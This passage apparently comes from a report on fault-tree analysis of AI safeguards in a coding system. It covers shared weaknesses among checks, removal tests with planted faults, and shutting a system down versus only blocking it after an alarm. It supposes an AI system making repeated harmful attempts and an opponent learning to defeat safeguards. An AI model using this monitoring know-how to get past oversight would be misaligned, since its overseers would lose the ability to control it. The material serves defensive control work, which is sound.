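RAW deserves more weight here than it does for ordinary wear, because an opponent might learn to defeat a safeguard completely, which makes a failure probability of 1 a realistic case to plan for. The analyst should calculate RAW for the whole group of safeguards that one strategy could defeat. The coordinator's redundancy and monitoring each have a RAW of 9.3, but losing both multiplies the risk by 834.

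The company's response to an alarm also matters, and a stricter response can reduce risk more than a better detector. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 1 percent chance of going unnoticed and succeeding. If the company shuts the system down at the first alarm, the chance of at least one success stays at 1 percent, however persistent the system is. If the company only blocks the attempt and lets the system continue, that chance rises to 63 percent over 100 independent attempts.

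Limiting what an AI system can access reduces the chance of harm or the resulting damage even if no monitor notices the bad behavior, though the limits can still fail. A company should also recheck its safeguards after it retrains or replaces a model, since a failure rate measured on the old version may no longer apply.

### A procedure for spending

When nobody has credible probabilities, the analyst can start with structural importance, which doesn't require them. In the coding tree, structural importance is 0.41 for each event on the human-error path, 0.18 for each event on the coordinator path and 0.08 for each event on the path through the four checks. Events rank higher when fewer things have to go wrong on their path.

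The analyst should then redraw the tree, merging each group of checks that might share a weakness into one event. If code review, static analysis and testing count as a single event, that event and human approval each have a structural importance of 0.33, the same as each of the two events on the human-error path. The first path looked safer because the original tree listed similar checks separately. Redrawing the tree takes a few minutes and identifies the assumption most worth testing.

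When people disagree about a probability, a range is more informative than a compromise. Jackson and colleagues observe that work on catastrophic AI risks usually handles disputed figures with narrative and alternative scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. The analyst can narrow the dispute by finding the value at which the decision would change. In the coding tree, the first path contributes more risk than human error if static analysis and testing each fail more than about 3 percent of the time after code review has failed. Two experts who put that figure at 10 and 60 percent disagree about the total risk but agree that the first path contributes more.

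Removal tests can then replace some of the guesses. The company plants known faults in an isolated copy of the system and counts how many get through with all safeguards running. It repeats the test with one safeguard switched off, and again with a whole group off, such as every check that uses the same AI model. The increase in faults that get through measures what each safeguard adds to the others. Because agents behave differently in teams, the company has to rerun the whole system each time instead of adding up scores from separate tests.

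Such a test would need only about 2,000 planted faults. If the three automatic checks were independent and each missed 1 percent of faults, an average of 0.002 faults would get past all three. If the checks shared the weakness assumed earlier, the average would be 5, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1 percent. The result would show whether the first path deserves attention, although planted faults that are easier to spot than real ones would make the checks look too good.

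The test should measure the final outcome. For reviewers, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) does this by checking whether the final program is more correct than the original draft. It separately counts the faults a reviewer fixes and the working code the reviewer breaks. A reviewer that writes many plausible comments may have little effect on either count.

Only then is it worth ranking purchases by risk removed per dollar. The costs below are invented.

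| Purchase | Invented cost | Risk removed per $100,000 if checks are independent | Risk removed per $100,000 if they share a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the failures of human approval | $200,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.0000625 |
| Add an independent check that misses 30 percent | $100,000 | 0.00000007 | 0.000175 |
| Halve the probability of an override | $50,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Reducing overrides is by far the best purchase if the checks are independent, but the worst if they share a weakness. On average, the independent check removes more risk per dollar if there is at least a 0.5 percent chance that the automatic checks share a weakness as strong as the one assumed here. AI models failed together so often in the 2025 and 2026 tests that a manager would need unusually good evidence of independence to justify buying anything before the independent check.
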